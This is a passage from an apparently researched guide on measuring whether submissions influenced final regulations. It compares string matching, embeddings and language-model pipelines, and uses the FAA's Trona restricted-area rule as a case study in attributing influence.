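More importantly for measuring influence, the students rated whether the agency was answering the comment. A 5 means that the comment contains the exact argument the agency is responding to, whatever the agency decided. In the Trona docket, a comment proposing a temporary flight restriction would deserve a 5 beside the paragraph in which the FAA rejected the idea, so the commenter would be wrong to read that 5 as a success.

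### An audit of editorial and substantive changes

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used cosine similarity for a harder job and then checked whether it had worked. They studied rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and wanted to know what had happened to each obligation between the proposed rule and the final one. Their classifier compared the two versions and assigned a label by score:

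| Cosine similarity | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Unchanged |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | Edited: new wording, same duty |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | Modified: the duty itself changed |
| Below 0.55, or no counterpart | Dropped |

Obligations that appeared only in the final rule counted as new. The key threshold, 0.85, was meant to separate editorial changes from substantive ones.

To check the labels, the two researchers coded 150 pairs by hand. These included all 116 obligations that the classifier had labeled "edited" or "modified" and that at least five commenters had addressed. The other 34 came from the remaining classes. Each researcher worked alone, followed rules fixed in advance, and did not see the similarity score or the classifier's label. They distinguished "edited" from "modified" by asking whether a regulated party would have to behave differently to comply with the final version.

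Two people labeled the 150 pairs, disagreed on six, and settled those together. Their kappa on the choice between "edited" and "modified" was 0.816 over 134 pairs, so they made this distinction consistently. The classifier's kappa against their settled labels was 0.137 over 129 pairs, which is hardly better than chance.

The published error rates work back to these counts:

| | Readers: edited | Readers: modified |
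|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: edited** | 13 | 52 |
| **Classifier: modified** | 4 | 60 |

The classifier agreed with the readers on 73 of the 129 pairs, or 57%. Labelling every pair "modified" would have matched the readers on 112, or 87%, though with a kappa of zero. Nearly all of the classifier's errors understated the change. When it labelled a change substantive, it was right 94% of the time, but it labelled 52 changes that would alter a regulated party's behaviour as mere editing. Among the 116 heavily discussed obligations, replacing the classifier's labels with the human ones shrank the "edited" group from 58 to 15.

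The classifier did better at spotting obligations that were unchanged, dropped or new, so its failure was limited to telling whether an agency had changed a duty or only its phrasing, which is an important distinction for commenters.

The audit is limited because both coders were the study's own authors, who may share blind spots, and because heavily discussed obligations may be harder to classify than ordinary ones. The results also depended on a setting unrelated to meaning. Fan and Yao normally let an obligation match its counterpart anywhere in the final rule. When they required both to be in the same numbered section, the share labelled "modified" rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, because the EPA often renumbers provisions that it otherwise keeps.

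### Why a reversed duty still scores high

Fan and Yao attribute the failure to the fact that cosine similarity tracks how much of the surface text survives, while the readers were judging what the text requires. An invented pair shows how far apart the two can be:

- *A holding under 50 hectares is required to report monthly.*
- *A holding under 50 hectares is not required to report monthly.*

The two sentences share ten words in the same order and concern the same farms and report. An embedding model encodes each sentence as a single list of numbers, and "not" is a small part of what that list represents. If the first sentence were the draft and the second the final rule, the farmers' union would have won everything it asked for, whereas in the reverse order it would have lost an exemption it already had. The cosine is the same in both cases because swapping $u$ and $v$ in the formula doesn't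 change the result.

Similarity scores can be higher for opposite statements than for harmless rewordings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about grants for which additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence produced 0.98. Any threshold low enough to accept the rewording therefore also accepts the negation. Short texts have the same problem. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, three embedding models scored "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. The model that gave 0.96 scored "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same thing, at only 0.92.

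Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opitz and Michail found that two popular models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both contain a decimal point. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. Changing the 50 hectares in the invented sentence to 5 would take away most of the benefit to the union's members but might barely change the sentence's embedding.

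A careful user might try a cleverer comparison and ask whether the final text is closer to the request than the draft was. A benchmark called NevIR comes close to testing this. It presents two passages that differ only by a negation, along with two questions, each of which fits one passage. A system passes only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tried many systems:

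| System | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Word weighting (TF-IDF) | 2.0% |
| The bi-encoder that Xing and colleagues started from | 11.1% |
| Best bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| Best cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| Best language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) | 77.3% |
| People | 100% |

Scores below 25% are possible because a system that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times and fails every pair. Cross-encoders, which can compare the texts word by word, do better, as one would expect. Extra training on negation raised bi-encoders to around 50%, but van den Elsen and colleagues found that the improvement didn't carry over to a different negation test. The language models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher.

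### Drawing up a shortlist

Embeddings are much more useful for choosing which pairs to examine more closely. In a separate step of the EPA study, Fan and Yao used a cosine of at least 0.3 to select 398,509 pairs of comments and obligations, then had a language model judge each one. It kept 20,126 of them, about 5%. A shortlist that is 95% wrong would be useless as a list of influences, but it works well as a set of candidates for a more careful judge to review.

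The cut-off for a shortlist depends on the model and the documents. Kim and colleagues drew their pairs of subsections from those scoring at least 0.85, far above the EPA study's cut-off, and annotators still judged 2,417 of the 4,721 unrelated. A cut-off set too high can also lose real matches, because no later step can recover a pair left off the shortlist. Fan and Yao did not measure how many they lost this way. Kim and colleagues did check, by having an annotator read 213 pairs from below their cut-off, and the only related ones were two pieces of boilerplate. Anyone with a submission and a final text can run the same check on a few dozen rejected pairs.

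Cosine scores, like exact matches, don't depend on who runs the program. The housing charity's director can set a low cut-off, because a bad candidate takes only a minute to read. But a person or another program still has to compare each candidate with the earlier draft and decide whether the final text does what the charity asked, does the opposite, or only discusses the same subject.

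## How language models link submissions to final texts

Unlike embeddings, a language model can compare the draft, the charity's request and the final provision, and classify the provision as granting the request, refusing it or only covering the same subject. The reliability of that classification depends partly on how the documents are given to the model. A user can put both files into one chat prompt, or a program can split the files into short passages and ask the model about one pair at a time.

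### One long prompt or thousands of short ones

In a chat, the model processes both files as one long sequence and writes its answer a few characters at a time. This procedure doesn't force it to compare all 16,000 pairs of recommendations and provisions. The reply doesn't record which pairs the model rejected, so the charity's director can't tell whether it considered a missing pair or skipped it.

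A pipeline splits the job into three steps:

1. A model extracts the provisions from the rule and the separate claims from the submission.
2. An embedding model retrieves the pairs that look similar enough to be worth checking.
3. A language model reads each remaining pair and chooses a label from a fixed list.

Every pair on the shortlist gets a verdict, so a sceptic can check a sample of the negative ones. But the model judges each pair with little context. One provision that Spangher and colleagues extracted from a rule on Alaska's Eagle River reads, in full, "Except for those authorized by the enforcing agency." A model that sees only those words can't tell what the exception is to.

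### Passages that go missing

Comparing whole documents is harder for models than comparing sentences. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) contains 224 sets of related government documents, each pairing English with German, French or Italian, in which people marked the words that differ in meaning. Language models and smaller encoder models both did poorly on these documents compared with their results on single sentences, text in a single language and artificial examples. Comparing two English files is easier, but a model that compares two sentences well may still not compare two reports equally well.

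*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) also directly measured how often a model misses passages in real submissions. It used Google's gemini-2.5-flash to search public comments on US AI policy and extract every sentence that cited a source. Measured against human annotations of 101 comments, the model's recall was 90% and its precision 82%. Citations are fairly easy to spot because they come with a link, a footnote or a reference. A model could well miss more than one in ten requests for a rule change, which may have no such marker.

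Pipelines can also lose a passage before it reaches the language model. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) processed 4,322 submissions about the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law. Their pipeline labels the topics in each submission and attaches a quotation to each label. It does not link submissions to a final text, but any pipeline that did would need the same first steps. The team found that the worst losses came from scanning PDFs and splitting them into paragraphs, because no later step could repair a page whose columns the scanner had read in the wrong order.

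The splitting step gave each PDF paragraph a score and withheld low scorers from the model:

$$\text{score} = 0.55\,\ell + 0.45\,\alpha - 0.35\,\delta$$

Here $\ell$ rises with the paragraph's length, $\alpha$ with its proportion of letters and $\delta$ with its proportion of digits, and each lies between 0 and 1. The cut-off was 0.50, with a fallback to protect short documents. A very short paragraph, with $\ell$ near zero, can't score much above 0.45 even if it contains no digits. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that the score works badly for tables and itemised recommendations. The housing charity's 40 recommendations are probably itemised, and some contain numbers ("cap deposits at 5 weeks' rent").

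Length limits cause similar losses. Fan and Yao initially showed their model only the first 1,400 characters of each comment, less than a page, which cut off the text in 19% of pairs. Raising the limit to 5,000 characters reduced that to 1% and changed the ratio of opposing to supporting comments by 3.8%. The effect on their totals was small, but the model would have missed an organisation's main request if it came on page twelve.

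The shortlist is another weak point, particularly if it relies on embeddings alone. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) examined legal searches in which BM25, a method that weights shared words by rarity, found every relevant document and an embedding model found none. BM25 had the advantage on longer queries, possibly because the extra text obscured the important part for the embedding model. Taking candidates from both methods adds little work and should miss fewer real matches.

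### Quotations that look like evidence

Users can protect themselves by asking for quotations and checking them against the source. A chat model generally writes quotations as it writes the rest of its answer, by predicting text, so they may not match the original.

The size of the problem varies widely between models. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), several models extracted parents' concerns from ten interview transcripts, each with a quotation from the parent. DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations appeared verbatim in the transcript 95% of the time, GPT-5.4's 47% and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's 41%. Ignoring punctuation raised the last two figures only to 59%. The instructions did not say that quotations had to be exact.

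Bertaglia and colleagues told the model not to paraphrase, shorten or correct quotations. Although they used a small model, gpt-5-nano, 99.1% of its 20,951 quotations matched the source, leaving about 190 without a match. The languages and tasks differed too much between studies to attribute the high match rate to the instruction alone.

That figure also counts fuzzy matches, which allow small differences. Tran and colleagues also used fuzzy matching and accepted matches with a similarity of 0.85 or more, based on the number of characters that differ. Inserting "not" into a 100-character sentence changes four characters and leaves the similarity at about 0.96. A check on legal wording therefore needs an exact search that ignores only differences in spacing and line breaks.

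Even an exact quotation may not support the sentence beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this for medical claims, using only quotations that had passed a verbatim check. On a strict standard, the quotations supported 79% of gpt-5-mini's claims, 62% of gpt-5.4-mini's and 36% of gpt-4.1-mini's. On a lenient standard, the figures were 99.8%, 99.5% and 87%, so the quotations were usually relevant but the claims often went beyond them. Longer claims were supported less often on the strict standard, with gpt-5.4-mini's rate falling from 77% for claims under 25 words to 52% for claims of 35 words or more. Another model, deepseek-v4-flash, did the scoring, so these figures are approximate.

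In a tracing task, a model would make the equivalent error if it wrote that the rule adopted the charity's deposit cap, appeals process and annual review, but cited a genuine quotation that mentions only the cap.

Models can also describe support that isn't there. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell that a cited page did not support a legal proposition. When models wrongly accepted a citation, they claimed about two-thirds of the time that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point. Some of the legal passages included quotations attributed to the cited page. In 92% of GPT-5's misses on the hard cases of this kind, the quoted words were not on the page, so a simple text search would have caught nearly all of those misses.

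### Inside the DOCKET pipeline

DOCKET, the dataset that Spangher and colleagues built from US rulemaking, is the largest attempt to link submissions to final texts with language models. It contains 42.3 million comments, but about 30.6 million of these were submitted to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, and the team has so far run only a test set of them through the pipeline. The results below come from about 8.3 million comments with readable text.

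The pipeline works as follows:

1. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini extracts provisions from the rules, which gives 301,892 from proposed rules and 374,026 from final ones.
2. MinHash groups near-identical comments, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B breaks a representative comment from each group into claims, 13.6 million in all.
3. gpt-5-mini aligns each proposed rule with its final version and labels every provision the same, modified, removed or added.
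4. A bi-encoder embeds the claims and provisions and retrieves the most similar pairs.
5. A cross-encoder rescores those pairs, and any that score above 0.20 go forward.
6. gpt-5-mini reads each remaining pair and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether they match.

Similar matching links comments to the agency's published responses. The final step left 494,487 links between claims and provisions of final rules.

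Spangher and colleagues report F1 scores for the two filters. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that punishes a low value of either:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The charity's list, with 67% precision and 80% recall, would have an F1 of 0.73. On 2,982 pairs held back from training, the bi-encoder scored 0.49 and the cross-encoder 0.69. The cross-encoder learned from gpt-5-mini's labels, and the labels on the held-back pairs apparently came from the same model. If so, 0.69 measures how well the cross-encoder predicts gpt-5-mini's verdicts, which could themselves be wrong.

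Results varied widely by agency. The cross-encoder's F1 was between 0.73 and 0.81 for four agencies, including the FAA, and below 0.1 for six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. Those six had between one and 25 real matches each to test on, so their scores are very uncertain. Still, the average is a poor guide to how the filter would do on a particular agency's rule. The low cut-off of 0.20 helps, since it sends doubtful pairs to the judge instead of discarding them.

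The judge itself has no F1 score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave the same verdict as the judge on 92.9% of 1,000 pairs, so the verdicts do not depend heavily on which of the two models is used.

### What happened to 1,000 matched comments

A match at this stage means only that a claim and a provision concern the same thing. To measure uptake, Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 matched pairs in which the agency had modified the provision or added it after the proposal, and had gpt-5-mini give each pair one of four labels. "Direct uptake" requires specific phrasing that is in the comment but was not in the proposal, while "responsive" covers concerns that the rule addresses in the agency's own words. The other two labels are "topical only" and "opposed".

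| Label | Modified provisions (800) | Added provisions (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake | 10.8% | 26.0% | 13.8% |
| Responsive | 11.8% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Topical only | | | 35.0% |
| Opposed | | | 35.4% |

About 70% of the matched pairs showed no uptake, even though all had passed three rounds of matching. A user who counted every match as a success would be wrong most of the time.

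The 13.8% direct uptake rate is not the success rate of an average comment, because the sample leaves out comments that matched nothing and provisions that the agency kept unchanged or deleted. The rate also depends on the sample's mix of 800 modified and 200 added provisions. In the full dataset, added provisions outnumber modified ones by 71,857 to 12,466. If the sample had followed that ratio and the rate for each type had stayed the same, direct uptake would have been about 24%.

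The column for added provisions is less trustworthy than the other. When an agency keeps a provision but renumbers or restructures it, the alignment step tends to record one removal and one addition. For added provisions, the classifier received only the claim and the final text, so old wording would look new. An audit by a larger model merged 1,966 such pairs, but in any that remained, language from the agency's own draft could appear to have come from a comment.

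The labels fit well with what agencies said about the comments, a pattern that labelling pairs at random could not have produced. The rule took up a comment's wording 74% of the time when the agency agreed with the comment, 53.1% when it partly agreed, 2.6% when it disagreed, and 2.5% when it only acknowledged the comment.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the 13.8%. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Weighting the four rates by those shares, and counting the remaining comments as acknowledged, gives about 26%, almost twice 13.8%. Either the two results cover different mixes of comments or they count uptake differently. This discrepancy is too small to erase the gap between 74% and 2.6%, but it means a commenter can't treat 74% as a precise probability.

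### Whose words did the classifier compare?

Direct uptake concerns wording, so it matters whether the classifier read the comments as people wrote them. It probably read restatements instead. Spangher and colleagues say in the main text that the classifier received a claim along with the rule text, and every claim is a restatement by Llama-3.3-70B. The appendix calls this input a "comment", and the paper does not print the uptake prompt, which would have settled the matter. But the "comments" among the paper's top examples read like extracted claims, as the Trona one did.

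Llama was instructed to restate each point so that it made sense alone and referred specifically to a provision. The changes can be slight. In one example, the American Civil Liberties Union's letter objects to exemptions from "certain provisions of the Privacy Act of 1974", which becomes "certain Privacy Act provisions" in the claim. The meaning is the same, but a word-matching program would no longer find the longer phrase.

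A restatement can also create shared wording. For example, a tenant might write "tell us a month before you come round", which the model restates as "landlords should give 30 days' advance notice of entry". If the rule requires "30 days' advance notice", the classifier compares two texts that share a phrase, although the tenant's letter and the rule share almost no words. The tenant may well have made the point that the agency adopted, but the agency did not copy the tenant's language.

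Numbers and names are safer to rely on than other phrases because a restatement is more likely to preserve them. In one of the eight top candidates, which concerns an aircraft safety rule, the comment and the final text refer to the same numbered Bombardier service bulletin. The 36 days at Trona are another example. Other phrases can be checked by searching for them in the original comment, which is public. A human reader confirmed 80% of a sample of direct-uptake labels, but it is unclear from the paper whether that reader had the original letters.

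Another of the eight shows that a label about wording can hide what a commenter got. The Department of Transportation had proposed that airlines notify passengers when staff loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. The comment asked for a notice when a wheelchair was *not* loaded, but not necessarily when it was. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchairs are on board, including whether a device was too large to fit. The commenter got the notice about wheelchairs left behind, but airlines still have to report the ones they load, which the label "direct uptake" doesn't reflect.

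### One sentence in the prompt

The most useful result in DOCKET for anyone writing their own prompt is that an explicit instruction improved the judge that decides whether a response addresses a comment. Spangher and colleagues tested the judge against 274 labels from a reference set, built from an FCC proceeding in which the agency had cited individual comments by number. The judge's first version agreed with the reference set 67% of the time. Agreement rose to 96% after they specified that a response can address opponents of a position as well as its supporters.

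The errors were systematic. When the agency responded to a comment by rejecting it, the first version tended to label the comment "not addressed". The model apparently took "addressed" to mean something close to "accepted", a common meaning of the word.

Part of the gain may come from the judge accepting matches more readily. The reference set seems to consist of links that the FCC's citations had established. If all 274 were real, a judge that accepted every match would have scored 100%, and the test can't show how many false matches the new wording allowed. The printed prompt for matching claims to proposed provisions is generous, since a claim fails to address a provision only if the two are on completely different regulatory topics.

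*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which tests how well models compare two accounts of the same topic, defines a match differently from DOCKET. Its prompts require matching sentences to describe the same specific fact or claim with compatible meanings, and they rule out matches based only on broad similarity of topic. A Trona comment proposing a temporary flight restriction would match the FAA's paragraph rejecting it under DOCKET's rules, but not under these. Both definitions are reasonable, and neither hints at who wrote the comment or which answer anybody wants. Yet changing the definition can move the results by 29 percentage points, so two people who ask a chatbot whether a rule "addressed", "reflected" or "used" a submission may get different lists even if neither tried to influence the answer.

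Instructions for doubtful cases can also bias the results. The prompt for aligning proposed and final rules told the model to choose "modified" whenever it was unsure between that and another label. Telling it to choose "same" instead would have produced fewer changes that could be attributed to comments.

### Matching comments to EPA obligations

Fan and Yao's matcher had a narrower task than DOCKET's uptake classifier, and they checked it more carefully. For each shortlisted pair of a comment and a proposed obligation, GPT-5 classified whether the comment substantively addressed the obligation, and whether it supported it, opposed it or suggested a change. GPT-5 labeled 20,126 of the 398,509 candidate pairs (5.05%) as addressing the obligation, and these pairs covered only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations.

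The two researchers then labelled 100 pairs independently, without seeing GPT-5's answers. They agreed on every pair about whether the comment addressed the obligation, and each had a kappa of 0.82 with the model. On the comment's stance, the model's kappa with each researcher was about 0.70. GPT-5 was clearly good at this task, far better than the study's similarity classifier was at telling edited duties from changed ones.

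The audit sample had 49 addressing pairs out of 100, whereas 95% of the full set were negative. With so many negatives, even a low error rate among them would mean many missed links. If 2% of the 378,383 pairs the model rejected were real links, it would have missed about 7,600, over a third as many as it found. Fan and Yao say they did not measure recall for either the matcher or the extraction of obligations.

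Their labels also don't cover the final text. The matcher identifies whether a comment discussed an obligation, and a separate step, which performed poorly, determines what happened to that obligation. A user who wants to know whether the agency did what a comment asked needs both results, and the combined answer is only as reliable as the weaker step.

### Linking comments to revisions in Japan

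Ishii and Kameda (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Public Comments on Japan's Environmental Plans*, came closer to the whole task. For Japan's Sixth Basic Environmental Plan, the environment ministry published 382 pairs of comments and replies, along with a revised draft that highlighted every change. They gave ChatGPT 4o each comment and its reply separately, with the full list of changes, to identify any clearly related ones. It linked 84 of the 382 comments (22%) to at least one change.

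The design has two strengths. Every candidate was an actual revision, so the model could not credit a comment with a passage already in the draft. The prompt also instructed the model to rely on the words added and deleted, not on the surrounding context alone.

The draft mentioned problems with bears, and one commenter argued that deer were doing more serious damage by stripping forests of undergrowth and raising the risk of landslides. The ministry replied that it would add a sentence about deer, and the model correctly linked the comment to that addition. The prompt included the ministry's reply, so this was not a difficult case.

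Other parts of the prompt make the total harder to interpret. The model also received a score from 1 to 4 for how far the ministry had granted the request, with advice to prioritize scores of 3 and 4 because they were more likely to correspond to real changes. Ishii and Kameda found that the links mostly followed those scores, but this advice made that result almost inevitable.

In several cases, however, the model linked a comment to a revision although the ministry's reply did not seem to accept the comment. Ishii and Kameda suggest that these links may reveal contributions that officials did not acknowledge. They may equally be false matches, because the ministry could have shared a commenter's concern about a forest and revised the text for its own reasons. Human readers could have checked the disputed links against the text, but the study compared the model with human evaluators on a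 different task, scoring how well each reply answered its comment. On that task, ChatGPT's kappa with three evaluators ranged from 0.39 to 0.64, while the evaluators' kappas with one another ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

The comments in the ministry's file were summaries, so this study, like DOCKET, is better evidence about shared points than about shared wording.

### How models compare with algorithms

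| | String matching | Embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Misses most of it | Find much of it, but can score a reversed duty as a close match | Find it and can judge whether the duty changed, but may report a paraphrase as shared wording |
| Repeatability | Same result every time | Same result with the same model and settings | Answers can change between runs and between versions |
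| Inspectability | Displays the shared words | Give a score without a reason | Give reasons and quotations, which the user has to check |
| Cost for one submission | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Cents for short yes-or-no verdicts, more for long prompts or larger models |
| Sensitivity to the request | None once the settings are fixed | None once the settings are fixed | High |

Cost is hardly a reason to avoid language models any more. Spangher and colleagues paid $28 for verdicts on 1.99 million pairs of claims and proposed provisions, and about $340 for all the model calls in their study. Each verdict cost roughly 2,000 times less than Xing and colleagues paid per pair with GPT-4 in 2023. At the newer price, checking all 16,000 pairs from the charity's submission would cost about 23 cents, so the charity could check every pair instead of using a shortlist, which can miss matches.

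Repeatability is harder to achieve. Spangher and colleagues warn that companies update their models, so reproducing the labels exactly may require the original version. Bertaglia and colleagues ran their extraction at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in each answer, so a second run could select different passages. Saving every prompt, answer and model version lets others audit the first result even if they can't reproduce it.

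A model's written reasons can make readers trust its labels too much. A reason is much easier to understand than a cosine score of 0.87, but it comes from the same system that chose the label, and a model that has made a false match can write a fluent reason for it. The model's quotations are more useful because a program can check them. An exact search will show whether each quotation is in the submission or the final text, and a search of the earlier draft will show whether the wording was already there. This approach uses the model to find paraphrases and the older methods to test any claim about wording.

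Sensitivity to the request is the hardest difference to remove. A string-matching program has only a cut-off and a few penalties to set, so a user can't give it an opinion. A language model takes its definition of a match from the prompt, and anything else in the prompt can also affect its answer. A pipeline designer can use the same prompt for every pair of documents and leave out the sender's name. In the director's chat, however, the model's input includes both documents and the remark that the submission is the charity's own.

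## What a match shows about influence

Suppose the model ignores the director's remark, quotes both files exactly and finds a real match between the charity's point and a provision. The charity may still have had no influence on the provision. Both texts may draw on the same source, or dozens of other organisations may have asked for the same thing. The drafters may have planned the change already, or made it after a phone call from someone who never sent a submission. The charity may also have taken its point from the drafters' own draft.

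Ruling these out usually takes papers that the user hasn't uploaded. The Trona docket is small enough to check.

### Where the 36 days came from

The 36-day limit was in the proposal before anyone commented on it. The proposed regulatory text set only the hours and the notice period, but the FAA wrote in the preamble, on the same page, that the Navy would use the area "no more than 36 times per year", for at most two 2-hour blocks a day.

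The figure came from the U.S. Navy and described its existing use of the airspace. In *Establishment of Restricted Area R-2511 at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake* (2021), its environmental assessment, the Navy gives up to 36 days a year as "the current operations tempo for this airspace" and also considers an increase to 45 days. The Navy had invited public comments on a draft that June but received none, according to the FAA's *Notice of Availability of the Finding of No Significant Impact* (2022).

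| Date | Document | Limit on days and blocks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Navy's environmental assessment | Up to 36 days a year, at most two 2-hour blocks a day |
| 18 October 2021 | Preamble to the FAA's proposal | No more than 36 times a year, at most two 2-hour blocks a day |
| 18 October 2021 | Proposed regulatory text | None |
| Comment period to 2 December 2021 | Comment | Less than 36 days a year, two hours per active day |
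| 20 October 2022 | Final regulatory text | No more than 36 days a year, at most two 2-hour blocks a day |

The first date is a little uncertain, because the FAA later wrote that the Navy finalised its assessment in April 2022, but the proposal shows the order of events even without that date.

So the FAA did not get its limit from the comment. The commenter almost certainly took the figure from the proposal, and used it to argue that if the Navy needs the airspace so rarely, a temporary flight restriction would do. The FAA refused the temporary restriction, so the commenter lost on the point they cared about. The comment, at least as a model restated it, also gets the proposal slightly wrong. It says two hours a day, but the proposal's two 2-hour blocks make four, and the final rule kept the four.

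The comment and the final rule both have "days" where the FAA's preamble had "times". But the Navy's assessment already had "days", so the rule may not have taken the word from the comment.

Spangher and colleagues were looking for phrasing that the proposed rule lacked, but they gave their classifier the proposed provision without the surrounding preamble, so it could not find the earlier 36. A chatbot will have the same problem when a user uploads only the regulatory text of a draft.

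Between the two versions, however, the FAA moved the limits from the preamble into the regulatory text, which gave them legal force. It never explained why. Two other commenters had complained that nothing would stop the hours from growing once the area existed. The FAA replied that the limits were now part of the legal description, so raising them would take a new proposal and a 45-day comment period. Those two commenters may have prompted the move, or someone at the agency may have noticed the gap. If any comment influenced the limit, it was more likely one of theirs. But the FAA's summary of their complaint doesn't mention 36 days, so a search for shared wording would have pointed to the wrong person.

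### When hundreds of people ask for the same thing

Singling out one submission is sometimes feasible in rulemaking, because most provisions receive few comments. Among provisions in DOCKET that received any, the median was two comments after Spangher and colleagues merged near-identical letters. The most discussed provision received 284.

The US AI Action Plan, which drew 10,068 submissions, is a much harder case. IFP extracted an average of between six and seven recommendations per organisation, and many of them very likely overlap.

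Suppose 200 organisations asked for more public computing power for researchers, and the plan promised it. If any one letter had been missing, the plan would almost certainly have made the same promise because of the other 199. If influence means that the text would have been different without the submission, no single organisation had any, though all 200 together may have had a great deal. Each could honestly report that it belonged to a group whose request the government granted. But a model that reads only one organisation's letter will produce a list that looks like an individual success, and all 200 could get such a list.

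Some researchers deal with this by measuring the influence of groups instead of single submissions. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, assigns wins and losses to lobbying coalitions. A charity that wants credit for itself would need to find something in the plan, such as an unusual definition or a particular figure, that its own submission contained, then check that none of the other 10,067 did. Even then, without an earlier draft of the plan, it could not rule out that the drafters already had the idea.

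### Changes that were coming anyway

The FAA and the U.S. Navy were already planning to recall the airspace for air ambulances when the commenters at Trona asked for it. The Navy's assessment had described an agreement with recall procedures for "weather, emergencies, and medivac aircraft". The FAA's promise was therefore not a concession to the commenters, though it looked like one. Nothing like the promised chart note appears in the assessment's summary, so the note may have been a real response to the comments.

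It is often hard to see what decision makers had already planned. *Do Notice and Comment Periods' Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026) quotes Richard Thompson Ford, a law professor at Stanford, on an American Bar Association council's repeal of Standard 206, its diversity standard for law schools. Most commenters had asked the council not to repeal it. Ford suspected that most members had made up their minds beforehand, to placate the Trump administration. If he was right, anyone who had written in favour of repeal got what they asked for without affecting the decision. But this is only Ford's suspicion, and the council's papers might not show whether he was right.

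Where nobody can see the agency's plans, the next best evidence is how often agencies change provisions regardless of who writes in. Estimates vary widely. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared hundreds of proposed rules with their final versions and found that about a third of obligations survived unchanged and most disappeared. In DOCKET, about 43% of proposed provisions disappeared. Fan and Yao, in their study of EPA rules, classified fewer than 2% as dropped.

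The rules differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the matching. As Fan and Yao point out, a purely structural comparison like Leahey's can't match an obligation that the agency has rewritten, so it counts the obligation as removed. An organisation that asked for a deletion and got one might therefore think the odds of that had been one in fifty or about one in two, depending on which figure it used.

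### Do provisions that draw comments change more?

Fan and Yao also tested whether comments and changes are correlated. Of the 12,243 obligations the EPA proposed, 168 drew five or more commenters. The agency revised 69.0% of those and 51.5% of the rest, counting edits, substantive changes and deletions as revisions.

An odds ratio expresses the gap in a form that allows for other factors. The odds of revision are the share revised divided by the share not revised:

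$$\text{OR} = \frac{0.690/0.310}{0.515/0.485} \approx 2.1$$

Heavily discussed obligations had about twice the odds of revision, but something other than the comments could explain this. For example, an agency might rewrite 80% of the provisions in a controversial rule and 40% of those in a dull one without reading any comments on either. If nearly all the comments concern the controversial rule, the provisions they discuss will have a revision rate close to 80%, and the comments will appear to have influenced the agency.

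To allow for this, Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds ratio fell to 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. For a provision with a 51.5% chance of revision, that means a chance of around 62% if five people comment on it. The data would also fit anything from 47% to 75%, so comments may matter a good deal within a rulemaking or not at all.

Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised it. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported. If opposition drove revision, the first figure would probably be higher. The comparison is rough because some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and the two groups may have written about different kinds of provision.

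The result is less ambiguous for obligations that nobody commented on. The matcher found at least one commenter for only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, while the agency revised more than 6,300. Even if the agency had revised all 684, about nine in ten revisions would have been to obligations with no matched commenter. The matcher surely missed some comments, but it would have to have missed a great many to change this result. Other possible causes of the revisions include White House review, technical second thoughts, statutory deadlines and the threat of litigation.

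If an agency revised a provision you criticised, that is therefore only weak evidence that your criticism influenced it. In these rulemakings, which Fan and Yao chose partly because they had attracted attention, agencies revised about half of the provisions.

### Pressure outside the comment file

The U.S. Navy was the most influential participant at Trona, and it did not have to send a comment. It had been working on the environmental review with the FAA since December 2019, almost two years before the public saw the proposal. When commenters suggested raising the floor of the restricted area from 6,000 feet to 9,000 or 14,000 so they could fly underneath, the Navy decided this would not suit its weapons, and the FAA kept the floor at 6,000 feet.

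Private interests have similar routes. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research documenting extensive influence by organised commenters both before and during the formal comment stage. Fan and Yao list private meetings with officials, lobbying before an agency publishes its proposal, and lobbying the White House budget office, which reviews major rules. These activities may leave no trace in the comment file.

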